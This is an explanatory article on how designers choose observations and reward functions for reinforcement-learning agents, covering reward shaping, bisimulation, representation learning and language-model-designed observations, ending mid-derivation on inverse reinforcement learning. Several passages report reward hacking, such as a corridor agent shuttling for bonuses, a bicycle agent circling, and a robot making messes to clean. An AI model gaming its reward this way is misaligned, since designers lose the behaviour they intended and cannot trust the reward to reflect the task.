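# Automating the Design of Observations and Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning

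## What has to be designed before a reinforcement-learning agent can learn?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions with good consequences become more likely. Supervised learning, by contrast, uses examples labeled with the right answers, and unsupervised learning finds patterns in unlabeled data. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train agents to play Go and video games, control robots and design RNA molecules.

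Before a reinforcement-learning agent can learn on its own, a designer has to decide what information it receives and what earns it reward. Designers have mostly made both decisions by hand, in code written for a single task. Researchers have since tried to automate these decisions with machine learning. Some train networks to produce the agent's inputs. Others infer rewards from people's choices, use AI models to judge behaviour, or have language models write the reward code. Each of these methods replaces some part of the hand-made design, which has its own theory and well-known ways of going wrong.

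### States, observations and rewards

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. Time runs in steps. At step t the environment is in a state s_t, which contains everything about the situation that bears on what happens next. The agent takes an action a_t, the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s_t and a_t, and the agent receives a reward r_t. The rule by which the agent chooses its actions is its policy, nowadays usually a neural network. Training aims to raise the expected return, which is the sum of all rewards with later ones scaled down:

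G = r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away still counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value, but at γ = 0.9 it counts for almost nothing. Individual rewards affect the algorithm only through their discounted sum, and much bad reward design comes from forgetting this.

The agent rarely receives the state itself. It receives an observation, which is computed from the state by a function called the observation map. A Markov decision process that includes an observation map is called *partially observable*. A single quantity computed from the state or from raw data, such as a joint angle or the distance to a door, is a feature. The survey *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)* (Parker-Holder, Rajan and colleagues, 2022) describes an example from one of the first successes of deep reinforcement learning. Its designers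 turned the video frames to greyscale to simplify the learning problem, and stacked several consecutive frames into one observation so that it showed which way a ball was moving as well as where it was. If an observation map leaves out too much, situations that call for different actions look the same to the agent. Keeping too much, as raw frames do, uses more memory and computing time.

Second, the designer supplies the reward function, which gives the agent a numerical reward at each step. A standard exercise in simulated robotics is to make a two-legged walker move forward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward for this task that adds terms for staying upright and moving forward and subtracts a penalty for motor effort. The designer has to choose these terms and the weight of each.

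Reinforcement learning assumes that one number per step can express a goal. This assumption, known as the reward hypothesis, holds that whatever people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, rather than confirming or refuting it outright. In practice, most designers take it for granted and worry about which number to use.

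### The reward and the task metric

A designer usually has some measure of success that is separate from the reward, such as whether the robot opened the door or how many parcels it delivered in an hour. This measure is the task metric. Using it as the reward presents two problems, which *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) illustrates with self-driving cars. First, nobody has a perfect definition of good driving, so designers fall back on what they can measure, such as the absence of collisions. Second, a car that earns its reward only at the end of an accident-free trip gets no signal during the trip.

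A sparse reward is zero except when the agent succeeds, while a dense reward gives some signal at most steps. Sparse rewards are hard to learn from because an untrained agent behaves more or less at random. If random behaviour never succeeds, every episode returns zero and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. An agent that steps forward or back at random needs on average about n² steps to reach the end of a corridor n steps long. That is about 100 moves for a 10-step corridor and 10,000 for a 100-step one, and a robot hand with twenty joints has a much larger space to explore.

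So the designer looks for some other reward R that trains well, and judges it by the task metric. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, a system in which a language model writes reward code, state the aim compactly, adapting an earlier definition by Singh and colleagues. Let A(R) be the policy that a training algorithm A produces when it trains on R, and let F be the task metric. The reward design problem is to choose the R that maximises

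F(A(R)).

Evaluating F(A(R)) requires training an agent on the reward function R and seeing what it does. The design problem is therefore a search in which each candidate reward needs a training run. Parker-Holder and colleagues use the same structure for every design choice in reinforcement learning. An inner loop adjusts the policy to maximise return under fixed settings, and an outer loop varies the settings and scores the trained policy. They add that results differ widely between training runs, even with identical settings, so a good reward can score poorly in a single run.

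Training agents on many candidate reward functions can take too long to be practical. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues compared 5,196 reward functions for a small grid game, training ten agents on each with a simple algorithm. Agents built on neural networks took three to eleven minutes each to train, so the researchers considered the same comparison infeasible and cut the list to 107. Even at three minutes a run, the full set would have taken one machine more than a hundred days per algorithm. Automatic reward search uses a program to propose and revise candidates in this outer loop, which a person working by hand does a few at a time.

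The task metric is not always the best reward for an agent, even when it can be used as one. Sorg, Singh and Lewis explain why in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010). They separate the designer's objective reward from the reward the agent receives, and consider agents with limits, such as planning only a few steps ahead. In one of their test worlds, a simulated bird looks for worms at the ends of dead-end corridors. The designer's objective is 1 for each worm eaten and 0 otherwise. If the nearest worm lies beyond the bird's planning depth, every action looks equally worthless under that objective, and a different reward can lead the bird to eat more worms. The reward that best serves the designer's objective therefore depends on the agent as well as the task.

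### Shaping a reward in a corridor

Reward shaping means adding intermediate rewards so that an agent can learn a task whose real reward is rare. It is the most common remedy for sparse rewards, but a small example shows how it can go wrong.

Suppose an agent in a corridor starts ten steps from the goal and gets a reward of 1 for reaching it. To help the agent along, the designer adds 0.1 for every step forward. An episode ends at the goal or after 100 steps, and γ is 1, so rewards add up without discounting. An agent that walks straight to the goal earns 10 × 0.1 + 1 = 2.0. An agent that alternates between stepping forward and back for the whole episode never reaches the goal, but its fifty forward steps earn it a higher total, 50 × 0.1 = 5.0.

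If the observations include the time left, the agent can do better still. It shuttles for 90 steps, collecting a reward of 4.5, and then walks to the goal for another 2.0, for a total of 6.5. An agent that observes only its position cannot reliably do this, because it cannot tell step 5 from step 95. Even in this example, the behavior that a reward function produces depends on what the agent observes.

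The reward in the corridor is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what the designer wants. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high proxy reward without doing what the designer wanted, and theorists have given it a precise mathematical definition. The training algorithm is working correctly when this happens, because it has found the policy with the higher return. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives a similar household example, in which a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes may make new ones in order to clean them.

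Something very similar happened when Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, use this case to introduce the solution that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999.

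Their idea is to attach the bonus to places instead of movements. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher the closer the state is to success. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

(F is the customary letter here too, but this F takes two states as arguments and is unrelated to the task metric.) In the corridor, let Φ be −0.1 times the number of steps left, so that the start has potential −1 and the goal 0. A step forward still earns a reward of 0.1, but a step back now earns −0.1, so the loop no longer yields a net gain.

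| Behaviour in the corridor | Goal reward only | With 0.1 per forward step | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Shuttle for all 100 steps | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Shuttle for 90 steps, then walk to the goal | 1.0 | 6.5 | 2.0 |

Along any path from s_0 to s_T, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once in the discounted sum of shaping rewards, leaving γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). If the final state has potential zero, which the theorem requires when γ = 1, the sum is −Φ(s_0). The agent's actions can't affect its starting state, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

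Klassen's slides give a different proof of the same result. It starts from the optimal action value Q*(s, a), the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. Subtracting Φ(s) from Q*(s, a) gives the optimal action values of the shaped problem. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, the ranking of the actions does not change. The argument holds for any policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) later extended the result and characterised all the changes to a reward function that leave the optimal policies unchanged.

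The theorem leaves the choice of Φ open. In principle, the ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, which is the return an agent can expect from that state if it acts as well as possible. With that potential, every state has a value of zero in the shaped problem, and learning becomes easy. A designer who knew those values would hardly need to train an agent, so in practice designers guess the potential. For a grid world in which moves succeed 80% of the time, Klassen's slides use the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. The distance divided by 0.8 is roughly the number of steps a sensible agent would need.

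It is less clear how much potential-based shaping helps on harder problems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared it with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found only a marginal gain in learning speed. However, the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to how the designer scaled them, which is useful because the weights must otherwise be tuned by hand.

The guarantee protects only the original reward, even if that reward leaves out something the designer wanted. In the last row of the table, the agent wastes 90 steps without losing any reward, because the original reward did not penalize time either. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* gives the example of an agent in a maze that earns more the nearer it is to the goal, and learns to go around the maze instead of through it. If the designer replaced that reward with a sparse reward for reaching the goal and added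 a perfect potential, the agent could still collect the reward by going around, because the new reward would not require it to go through the maze.

### How designers work in practice

The standard textbook by Sutton and Barto advises that a reward should express what the agent is to achieve, not how. Booth and colleagues observe that few designers follow this advice, and that the textbook itself departs from it by adding an exploration bonus to one of its algorithms. Of the 24 expert practitioners they surveyed, 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. Ma and colleagues cite the same survey as finding that 89% thought their final reward was sub-optimal. Booth and colleagues also cite an earlier review of research on autonomous driving, which found trial and error in every publication it covered.

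Booth and colleagues watched 30 people design reward functions by trial and error for the grid game, in which food lies in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The task metric is the number of steps, out of 200, that the agent spends without hunger. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function made up of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

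Although all the available algorithms could learn from the plain task metric, 97% of participants shaped the reward. In 53% of cases, the final reward function did not encode the task, meaning that in at least one grid layout, the best policy under it did worse on the task metric than the best policy under the plain reward. Of the submitted rewards, 83% were sound when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% were sound when they were in opposite corners.

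Recordings of participants thinking aloud suggest a cause. Most participants (83%) ranked the four conditions by how good each was to be in, then turned the ranking into numbers. Only 30% mentioned how the rewards would add up over time. One participant gave 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1.0 for being both, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. This ranking is reasonable, but as a reward function it has the same problem as the corridor loop. The best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, because 0.3 at every step outweighs a long walk to the food while thirsty.

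Booth and colleagues also found that rewards which work well under one set of training conditions often fail under another. When they ranked their 5,196 reward functions by task metric, the rankings with γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost uncorrelated (0.07). The corridor example illustrates how such a reversal can happen. With the naive bonus and γ = 0.99, shuttling earns 3.19 and walking straight earns 1.87. With γ = 0.9, shuttling earns only 0.53 and walking straight earns 1.04, because the prize comes early while most of the shuttling bonuses come late and are heavily discounted. A designer who tested only at γ = 0.9 would see the agent walk to the goal and have no reason to suspect the reward.

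Most of the participants were graduate students, some were undergraduates, and they could qualify as experts by having taken a thorough course in reinforcement learning. The percentages may not apply to an experienced robotics team. But the participants only had to choose four numbers for a world of 16 or 36 cells, and real tasks are usually harder.

*Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle* (Dewey, 2014) argues that designing rewards becomes harder and more important as agents become more general and autonomous. An agent confined to a corridor has two actions, and a careful designer can check every loop. With more actions and places, more kinds of behaviour might earn the reward in unintended ways, and the designer has to rule out more of them in advance. Mistakes also matter more, because a more capable agent can do more damage with a wrong objective. *Concrete Problems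 in AI Safety* likewise predicts that reward hacking will become more common as agents and environments grow more complex. It notes that an agent can in principle execute arbitrary code from inside the video game *Super Mario*, which someone designing a reward for collecting coins would probably not anticipate.

Dewey's principle is an argument rather than a measurement, but the drop from 83% to 47% when the food moved one corner further away is the kind of result one would expect from it. Mathewson (2024) adds in *The Reward Problem* that people still program most reward functions explicitly, one environment at a time, and that reinforcement learning will not work in the real world if every new environment needs its own reward function before an agent can start learning.

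## Can the agent's observations be learned?

Machine learning can partly automate the design of an observation map. The usual tool is an encoder, a neural network that turns raw observations such as camera images into a shorter list of numbers, from which the policy chooses its actions. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car in a busy city. The car's cameras record the colour of buildings and the type of roadside trees, but the policy needs the positions and speeds of other vehicles and the state of the traffic lights.

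The encoder has to learn from a training signal which information matters, and the methods differ mainly in which signal they use.

### Which states can share an observation?

State abstraction means treating several states as one. Bisimulation is a strict test of whether this is safe. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to bisimilar states. An observation map may merge such states. The definition refers to itself, but an algorithm can apply it to a finite set of states. It starts with all states in one group, splits any group whose members differ, for some action, in reward or in the probability of reaching each group, and stops when no group needs splitting.

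*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni et al., 2025) expresses the same requirement as two conditions on an encoder φ. Under the reward prediction condition, φ(s) and the action must determine the reward. Under the self-prediction condition, they must also determine the probabilities of the next φ(s′). Neither condition requires φ(s) to hold enough information to reconstruct the image.

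Take a grid of two rows and three columns. The agent starts in the top middle cell and can move up, down, left or right. Each cell of the left column has a key, and the agent picks one up on entering. If it enters the right column with a key, it earns a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Without a key, nothing happens there. The full state is the agent's cell plus whether it has a key.

The row makes no difference to the task. From either middle cell, a move left leads to a key, a move right leads to the exit column, and a move up or down stays in the middle column. The top and bottom cells of a column are therefore bisimilar, and the observation map can leave out the row. But it can't safely leave out whether the agent has a key, because a move right from the middle column gives a reward of 1 with a key and 0 without one.

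| What the agent observes | Different observations, at most | Moves needed, without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Cell and key | 12 | 3 |
| Column and key | 6 | 3 |
| Cell only | 6 | 4 |
| Column only | 3 | 7 on average |

An agent that observes only its column has to follow the same rule every time it is in the middle. If the rule is "go left", the agent never leaves, and if the rule is "go right", the agent never gets a key. The best it can do is choose left or right at random with equal probability. It then takes three moves on average to reach a key, one to return to the middle and three more on average to get out.

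The third row of the table is less obvious. An agent that observes its cell but not the key can go left along the top row, step down, and come back along the bottom row. Its row then indicates whether it has fetched the key. Removing the agent's row from its observations was harmless while the key was visible, but adds three moves on average once the key is hidden. So a feature's value depends on which other features the agent observes, and testing features one at a time can mislead a designer.

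Exact bisimulation is all or nothing, which is awkward for continuous states, where hardly any two are exactly equivalent. A bisimulation metric measures how far apart two states are instead. Echchahed and Castro give the standard definition, which in its common form is

d(x, y) = max over actions a of [ |R(x, a) − R(y, a)| + γ W(P(·|x, a), P(·|y, a)) ].

R is the reward, P gives the probabilities of the next states, and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance, measured by d, that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Moves in the grid are deterministic, so W is just the distance between the two next states. With γ = 0.9, two cells in the same column are at distance 0 if the agent has a key in both or in neither. In the middle column, a state with a key and a state without one are 1.66 apart. Of this, 1 is the difference in reward for moving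 right, and the rest comes from differences in what can happen afterwards.

The optimal values of two states never differ by more than their distance under the metric. In the middle column those values are 1 with a key and 0.81 without, a gap of 0.19, so the bound is loose. The metric compares states using the action for which they differ most, even if a good agent would never choose that action in one of them. It can also separate states that are mirror images, because it compares the same action in both, while "up" in one corresponds to "down" in the other. A variant, the lax bisimulation metric, allows different actions to match.

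### Features from graphs and codes

Before deep learning, designers mostly built features by hand. In tile coding, for example, the designer lays overlapping grids over a continuous space and tells the agent which tile it occupies in each grid. *Automated Reinforcement Learning* (Refaei Afshar, Vanschoren and colleagues, 2022) describes such methods as robust, well understood and light on computation, but the designer has to choose the number, shape and placement of the features.

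Work on automatic basis functions tried to remove that choice. A basis function is a feature used to approximate the value of a state as a weighted sum, V(s) ≈ w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s). The learning algorithm finds the weights, and a separate procedure constructs the functions φ. In 2005, Sridhar Mahadevan proposed proto-value functions, which come from a graph that links states one move apart. If W is the matrix of links and D the diagonal matrix of how many links each state has, the normalised graph Laplacian is

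L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2).

The procedure uses the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues as features, since these change most gradually from one state to its neighbours. In a long corridor, they are waves with long wavelengths along its length. They suit value functions that also change gradually, and because the graph contains no rewards, the same features can serve several tasks in one environment. But if a door makes one cell worth far more than the next, a few of these features fit the jump badly, and the graph does not show where the jump is.

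Other basis functions are built from the reward. Krylov bases use the expected reward now, one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, while Bellman error bases repeatedly add the current error in the value estimate as a new feature. Both converge slowly when γ is close to 1, because rewards far in the future then matter and each new feature adds only one more step. All of these methods also need a manageable set of states, which camera images do not provide.

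Marcus Hutter's feature reinforcement learning, published in 2009, starts from the agent's raw history of observations, actions and rewards. A map Φ turns each history into a state, and the method scores candidate maps by a coding cost:

Cost(Φ) = CL(states given actions) + CL(rewards given states and actions).

CL is the code length, the number of bits needed to write down a sequence using the frequencies found in it, including the bits that describe those frequencies. The best map has the lowest total code length. A map with too few states makes the rewards hard to predict, so they take more bits to write down, while too many states increase the bits needed for the state sequence.

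Suppose the agent in the grid observes only its column. If Φ uses the current column as the state, a move right from the middle sometimes earns 1 and sometimes 0, so recording the reward takes bits each time. If Φ also records whether the agent has visited the left column in this episode, and therefore whether it has the key, the state predicts every reward, and encoding the additional states takes only slightly more bits. If the grid also has a lamp that turns red or blue at random at every step, a map that includes the lamp needs one extra bit per step and saves none on the rewards. Keeping the key and dropping the lamp therefore takes the fewest bits, which matches the result of bisimulation.

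The criterion is no help until the agent has found some reward. While every reward is 0, no map can score better than one that sends all histories to a single state. Searching for a good Φ is also hard because the space of maps is enormous and has no gradient. In 2011, Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter made the search practical for small problems by restricting it to trees based on recent history and proposing random changes to them. Neural networks later made it possible to adjust features by gradient descent, though without Hutter's explicit penalty for keeping irrelevant ones.

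### Learning from pixels

The deep Q-network, which DeepMind introduced in 2013, learns its features and its behaviour together. The network takes in images from an Atari game and outputs Q(s, a), an estimate of the return from each action. Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. The same error adjusts every layer, so the early layers learn features that help predict returns. DeepMind's 2015 version used the same network design and settings for 49 games and played many of them at the level of a human tester. It scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where reaching the first reward requires a long sequence of correct moves.

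When rewards are rare, the return is a poor teacher for an encoder with millions of weights. Echchahed and Castro write that as environments grow more complex, end-to-end learning uses data less and less efficiently and generalises poorly even to minor changes. A common remedy is an auxiliary loss, an extra training objective that shares the encoder:

L = L_RL + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + …

L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, and each λ sets the weight of an extra loss. The extra losses can provide a signal at every step, even when the reward is always zero, but they are not guaranteed to help with the main task.

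Reconstruction trains a second network, the decoder, to redraw the observation from the features. The encoder must therefore keep enough information to recover the image, including scenery that is irrelevant to the policy. An inverse dynamics loss trains the encoder so that its features predict which action led from one observation to the next. This favours information about things the agent can control, so the features leave out a television in the background, but they can also leave out information the policy needs. In the grid, two successive cells are usually enough to tell which way the agent moved, so dropping the key from the features barely affects the loss.

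Contrastive losses train the encoder to recognise related observations. In CURL, a method from 2020, the related pair is two altered copies of one image, for example with different crops. Such methods typically use the InfoNCE loss,

L = −log [ e^sim(o, o⁺) / (e^sim(o, o⁺) + Σ e^sim(o, o⁻)) ],

where sim measures the similarity of two encoded observations, o⁺ is the partner of o, and the sum runs over unrelated observations o⁻. The loss falls when partners get similar features and unrelated images get different ones. It contains no reward, so it can't tell which differences matter. A television showing a different picture at every moment would make the images easy to tell apart, and this gives the encoder a reason to keep it. The choice of negatives also matters: if they are too easy, learning stalls, and very hard ones can hinder it.

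Self-predictive methods train the encoder, without negative examples, so that its current features and the actions taken predict its own features several steps later. Unlike reconstruction, this lets the encoder ignore unpredictable detail. But it also permits collapse, a useless solution in which the encoder gives every observation the same features, so the prediction is always right. Researchers prevent collapse by, for example, taking the target features from a slowly updated copy of the encoder or adding a loss for predicting rewards.

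Many of these methods also rely on data augmentation, training on randomly shifted, cropped or recoloured images so that these changes do not affect the policy's actions. The designer has to know which changes are harmless. Shifting an image can push a small but important object out of view, and changing colours can remove information the agent needs if the task is to pick up the red block.

### Training on distances between states

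A bisimulation loss trains the encoder so that the distance between two observations' features matches an estimate of their bisimulation distance. That estimate comes from rewards and transitions, so in principle the encoder drops the television and keeps the key. But when rewards are rare, most early experience contains only zero rewards, and all observations look equivalent. Echchahed and Castro describe cases in which the features collapse, and others in which they grow without limit. The policy also keeps changing during training, and the distances often change with it.

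Luo and colleagues tested how much the metric contributes. They compared five metric-based methods with two simpler ones across 370 combinations of task and noise in the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robots. One of the simpler methods, soft actor-critic (SAC), shapes its features only by the reinforcement-learning loss. The other, DeepMDP, adds reward prediction and self-prediction. To see how well an encoder removed noise, they took an observation, made a second one with the same task state but different noise, and drew a third at random. If Pos is the average distance in feature space to the matching observation and Neg to the random one, the denoising factor is

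(Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos).

It is 1 for an encoder that filters out all the noise and 0 for one that places matching observations no closer together than random ones.

Two of the metric methods did best overall, SimSR on tasks with direct measurements of the robot and RAP on images. SAC and DeepMDP also did well, while DBC, a common baseline for this kind of work, consistently did worst. Much of the difference came from parts other than the metric. When the researchers added layer normalisation, which rescales the features to a standard range, DeepMDP's score for making a four-legged robot run rose from 381 to 891 out of 1,000. SimSR, which already used self-prediction and its own form of normalisation, scored 847 on the same task.

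Luo and colleagues then trained separate encoders on one kind of loss at a time. The metric loss removed some noise, but self-prediction removed more, and adding the metric loss helped only marginally. They also note that the exact bisimulation metric would filter out irrelevant noise perfectly, but it is so hard to compute that all five methods approximate easier metrics that lack this general guarantee.

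Their study also casts doubt on a test that much earlier work had used to show robustness, in which greyscale videos play behind the robot. These videos were hardly more difficult than a plain background for SAC and DeepMDP. Random noise in every background pixel was far harder.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* that the usual bisimulation metric defines the reward gap imprecisely and fixes in advance how much rewards count relative to later states. Their revised metric compares state-action pairs and adapts the weighting during training. They report good results on two robotics benchmarks. After Luo's study, though, the baseline that new methods need to outperform is self-prediction with layer normalisation.

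### World models and the state of the field in 2026

A world model is a network that predicts how the environment will respond to actions, so that an agent can practise on predicted experience. The best-known series of world models is Dreamer, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the third version, DreamerV3, learns its features. The model keeps an internal state that combines the latest image with a memory of earlier ones. One loss trains it to reconstruct the image from this state, and another trains it to predict the reward and whether the episode continues. Two more losses reduce the difference between the state it predicts before receiving the next image and the state it computes afterwards. The policy then trains entirely on predicted sequences of internal states.

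Training an encoder to reconstruct the image provides a rich signal, but the reconstruction error weights everything by area. In an 84 × 84 pixel image, a 5 × 5 pixel target covers about 0.35% of the picture. The encoder can leave out the target and hardly increase its error, even if reaching the target is the whole task.

Morihira and colleagues removed the decoder and replaced its loss with one that pushes the correlation between each image feature and the matching feature of the internal state towards 1, and all other correlations between the two sets towards 0. An encoder that gives every image the same features can't achieve this, so the method doesn't need data augmentation to prevent collapse. On 20 control tasks and 50 robot-arm tasks, it performed about as well as DreamerV3 and trained 1.59 times as fast. Its clearest gains came on a new set of tasks with very small targets that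 they designed to expose this weakness.

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) bring back pixel prediction in *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control*, combining prediction of the next image with self-prediction over five steps. They reason that self-prediction makes features consistent over time, while predicting the image ties them to what happens. Adding the two losses did not help much. Putting small linear layers between the shared features and the self-prediction loss worked better, because the loss could then improve the features without applying to them directly. Across 28 control tasks, the combination beat the best earlier methods of both kinds on average, with the largest gains on simulated dogs and humanoids, which are among the hardest tasks.

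The two results may be compatible, because whether pixel prediction helps seems to depend on how much of the image matters to the task. Liu's tasks have plain backgrounds, so there is little irrelevant detail to predict, and the image loss is only one of several losses. Morihira's hardest tasks have targets so small that pixel prediction is likely to miss them.

The field has moved towards predicting the consequences of actions. Liu and colleagues note that methods that use these predictions only to train features now match or surpass DreamerV3 on a range of tasks, without generating imagined experience. The hard tasks remain difficult when data is limited, and their comparison gave each agent 500,000 steps. People still tune the balance between losses. For example, Liu and colleagues chose the self-prediction weight by trying values on two tasks, then used it for all 28.

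### Searching for sensors and writing observation code

An encoder can only filter the information it gets, so a robot designer also has to decide which measurements to provide. Even standard benchmarks differ on this. Kim and Ha (2020), in *Observation Space Matters*, point out that for the same one-legged hopping robot, the agent's observations include whether its foot is touching the ground in the DeepMind Control Suite but not in OpenAI Gym.

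Kim and Ha first compared hand-made sets of measurements on four simulated robots. On the three walking and running tasks, learning was slowest with only joint sensors and a motion sensor. Adding the robot's height and velocity helped a great deal. Adding foot contact made little difference, though engineers who design walking controllers by hand consider it essential. Adding the horizontal position slowed learning considerably on the hopper, but random numbers and a clock did no noticeable harm. Kim and Ha suspect that a measurement does harm only when it is deceptive, dominating early learning but later proving irrelevant.

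They then automated the choice with an algorithm that starts with the raw sensors, adds a random group of related measurements, trains an agent for 200,000 steps (30,000 on the simplest task), and keeps the group if the score improves. A second procedure removes useless measurements. It trains a policy while randomly blanking out some inputs, so that the policy does not rely too heavily on any one input. It then replaces one measurement at a time with random values and checks whether the score falls.

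The test's result depended on how many inputs were blanked. With 10% blanked, the hopper scored 1,051, and scrambling its horizontal position raised the score to 1,451, correctly marking the position as harmful. With only 1% blanked, the same scrambling cut the score from 2,685 to 983. The policy had come to depend on the harmful measurement, so the test would have rated it essential.

The search found observations that matched or beat both the raw sensors and the OpenAI defaults on three of the four robots. On the hopper, it chose velocity in nine of ten runs and never chose foot contact. It failed on the fourth robot, a runner called HalfCheetah, because the algorithm was set up to favour adding measurements and HalfCheetah seems to learn best from few. Like reward search, it also takes a lot of computation, since each candidate needs a training run.

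Language models can propose better candidates. Without running any trials, a model that can read the simulator's code may identify a measurement called "distance from hand to door handle" as relevant to opening a door. *DeLF* (Afshar and Li, 2024) has language models design and code both the observations and the actions for a given application. *Agent^2* (2025) gives a language model the environment's code and default observations and prompts it for more meaningful features. *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (Jain and Grossmann, 2025) instead adds the language model's recommended action to the agent's observations and lets the agent learn when to follow it.

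*Designing Observation and Action Models for Efficient Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) introduces LOAM, which aims to reduce the computing time needed to test such proposals. A language model starts from the raw environment and writes several candidate designs, each with its own observations and actions. Because the designs vary in quality from one attempt to the next, LOAM continually shifts computing time during training towards those that are performing best.

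A simple race shows how much this can save. Training 16 candidates for 10 million steps each takes 160 million steps. If the designer drops the worse half after every million steps until one candidate is left, then trains that one to 10 million, the total is 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 6 = 36 million. LOAM reallocates training continuously rather than in fixed rounds, and Yoon and colleagues report that choosing a winner adds no training overhead. Any race can drop a design that starts slowly but would have ended up best. Kim and Ha had a related problem with short trials, as their search produced much worse observations when each trial lasted fewer than 100,000 steps.

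Yoon and colleagues tested LOAM on two simulated robotics task suites, HumanoidBench and Isaac Lab. Agents using its designs consistently learned faster and reached higher final performance than agents using the handcrafted ones. This is the strongest sign so far that language models can take over observation design, at least in simulation. But the handcrafted designs are a modest standard, since Kim and Ha had already beaten some benchmark defaults with a simple search. The comparison also covers observations and actions together, and LOAM does not design the reward. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) uses a language model to search over observations and rewards jointly.

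### What people still choose

People still choose the sensors. Kim and Ha's algorithm selected from five groups of measurements that they had listed beforehand, and no encoder can recover the speed of a car outside the cameras' view. People also choose what a language-model agent observes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists plain text, structured data and screenshots as the options. Text works with any language model but loses the layout of a page. Screenshots preserve the layout but require a model that can process images.

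Researchers also choose the image resolution by hand. DeepMind's Atari agents used images of 84 × 84 pixels, and Liu and colleagues (2026) use the same size in colour. The observation format can affect training speed more than final performance. *Structural Design Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained DreamerV3 on a design task with three kinds of observation for up to 48 hours each. The best scores were 0.27, 0.28 and 0.29, but training ran at 279 frames per second with the fastest format and 112 with the slowest.

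Designers also decide how much the agent can remember. Liu and colleagues stack three frames, which is enough to show how fast something is moving but not whether the agent picked up a key a hundred steps ago. A recurrent network, such as the one in Dreamer, can carry information for longer, but the designer has to include it and it has to learn what to keep during training.

In simulation, the designer chooses which of the simulator's variables to expose. The eight Isaac Lab tasks in *GenPO* (2025) include a four-legged robot on flat ground that observes 48 numbers and another on rough ground that observes 235. The extra 187 are ground heights at points around the robot. A simulator can supply these exactly, but a physical robot must estimate them with cameras or laser scanners, so a policy that relies on them may fail outside the simulator. Errors in estimated features can also give an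 agent ways to earn reward without doing the task.

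## Can a reward function be learned from people?

Many people can drive but could not write down a formula for good driving, and most of them can tell which of two drives was better. Researchers can use either ability to learn a reward function instead of writing one by hand. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations, while preference-based methods fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of short clips. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a policy on the learned reward.

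### Working backwards from a demonstration

Inverse reinforcement learning takes behaviour as its input and returns a reward function under which that behaviour is optimal, or nearly so. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out three algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The simplest assumes a finite set of states and complete knowledge of the expert's policy. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains the condition it rests on. Call the expert's action in each state a₁. The expert's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

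(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward of each state, and P₁ and P_a contain the probabilities of moving between states under a₁ and a. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the return from each state if the agent follows the expert's policy forever. So the condition requires that taking a different action once, then going back to the expert's policy, never raises the return.

Take a corridor of three cells with rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃ from left to right. The expert always steps right, and keeps pushing against the wall once it reaches the end. If the only alternative is to step left, and γ = 0.9, the condition becomes three inequalities:

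r₁ ≤ 0.1r₂ + 0.9r₃

r₁ + 0.9r₂ ≤ 1.9r₃

r₂ ≤ r₃

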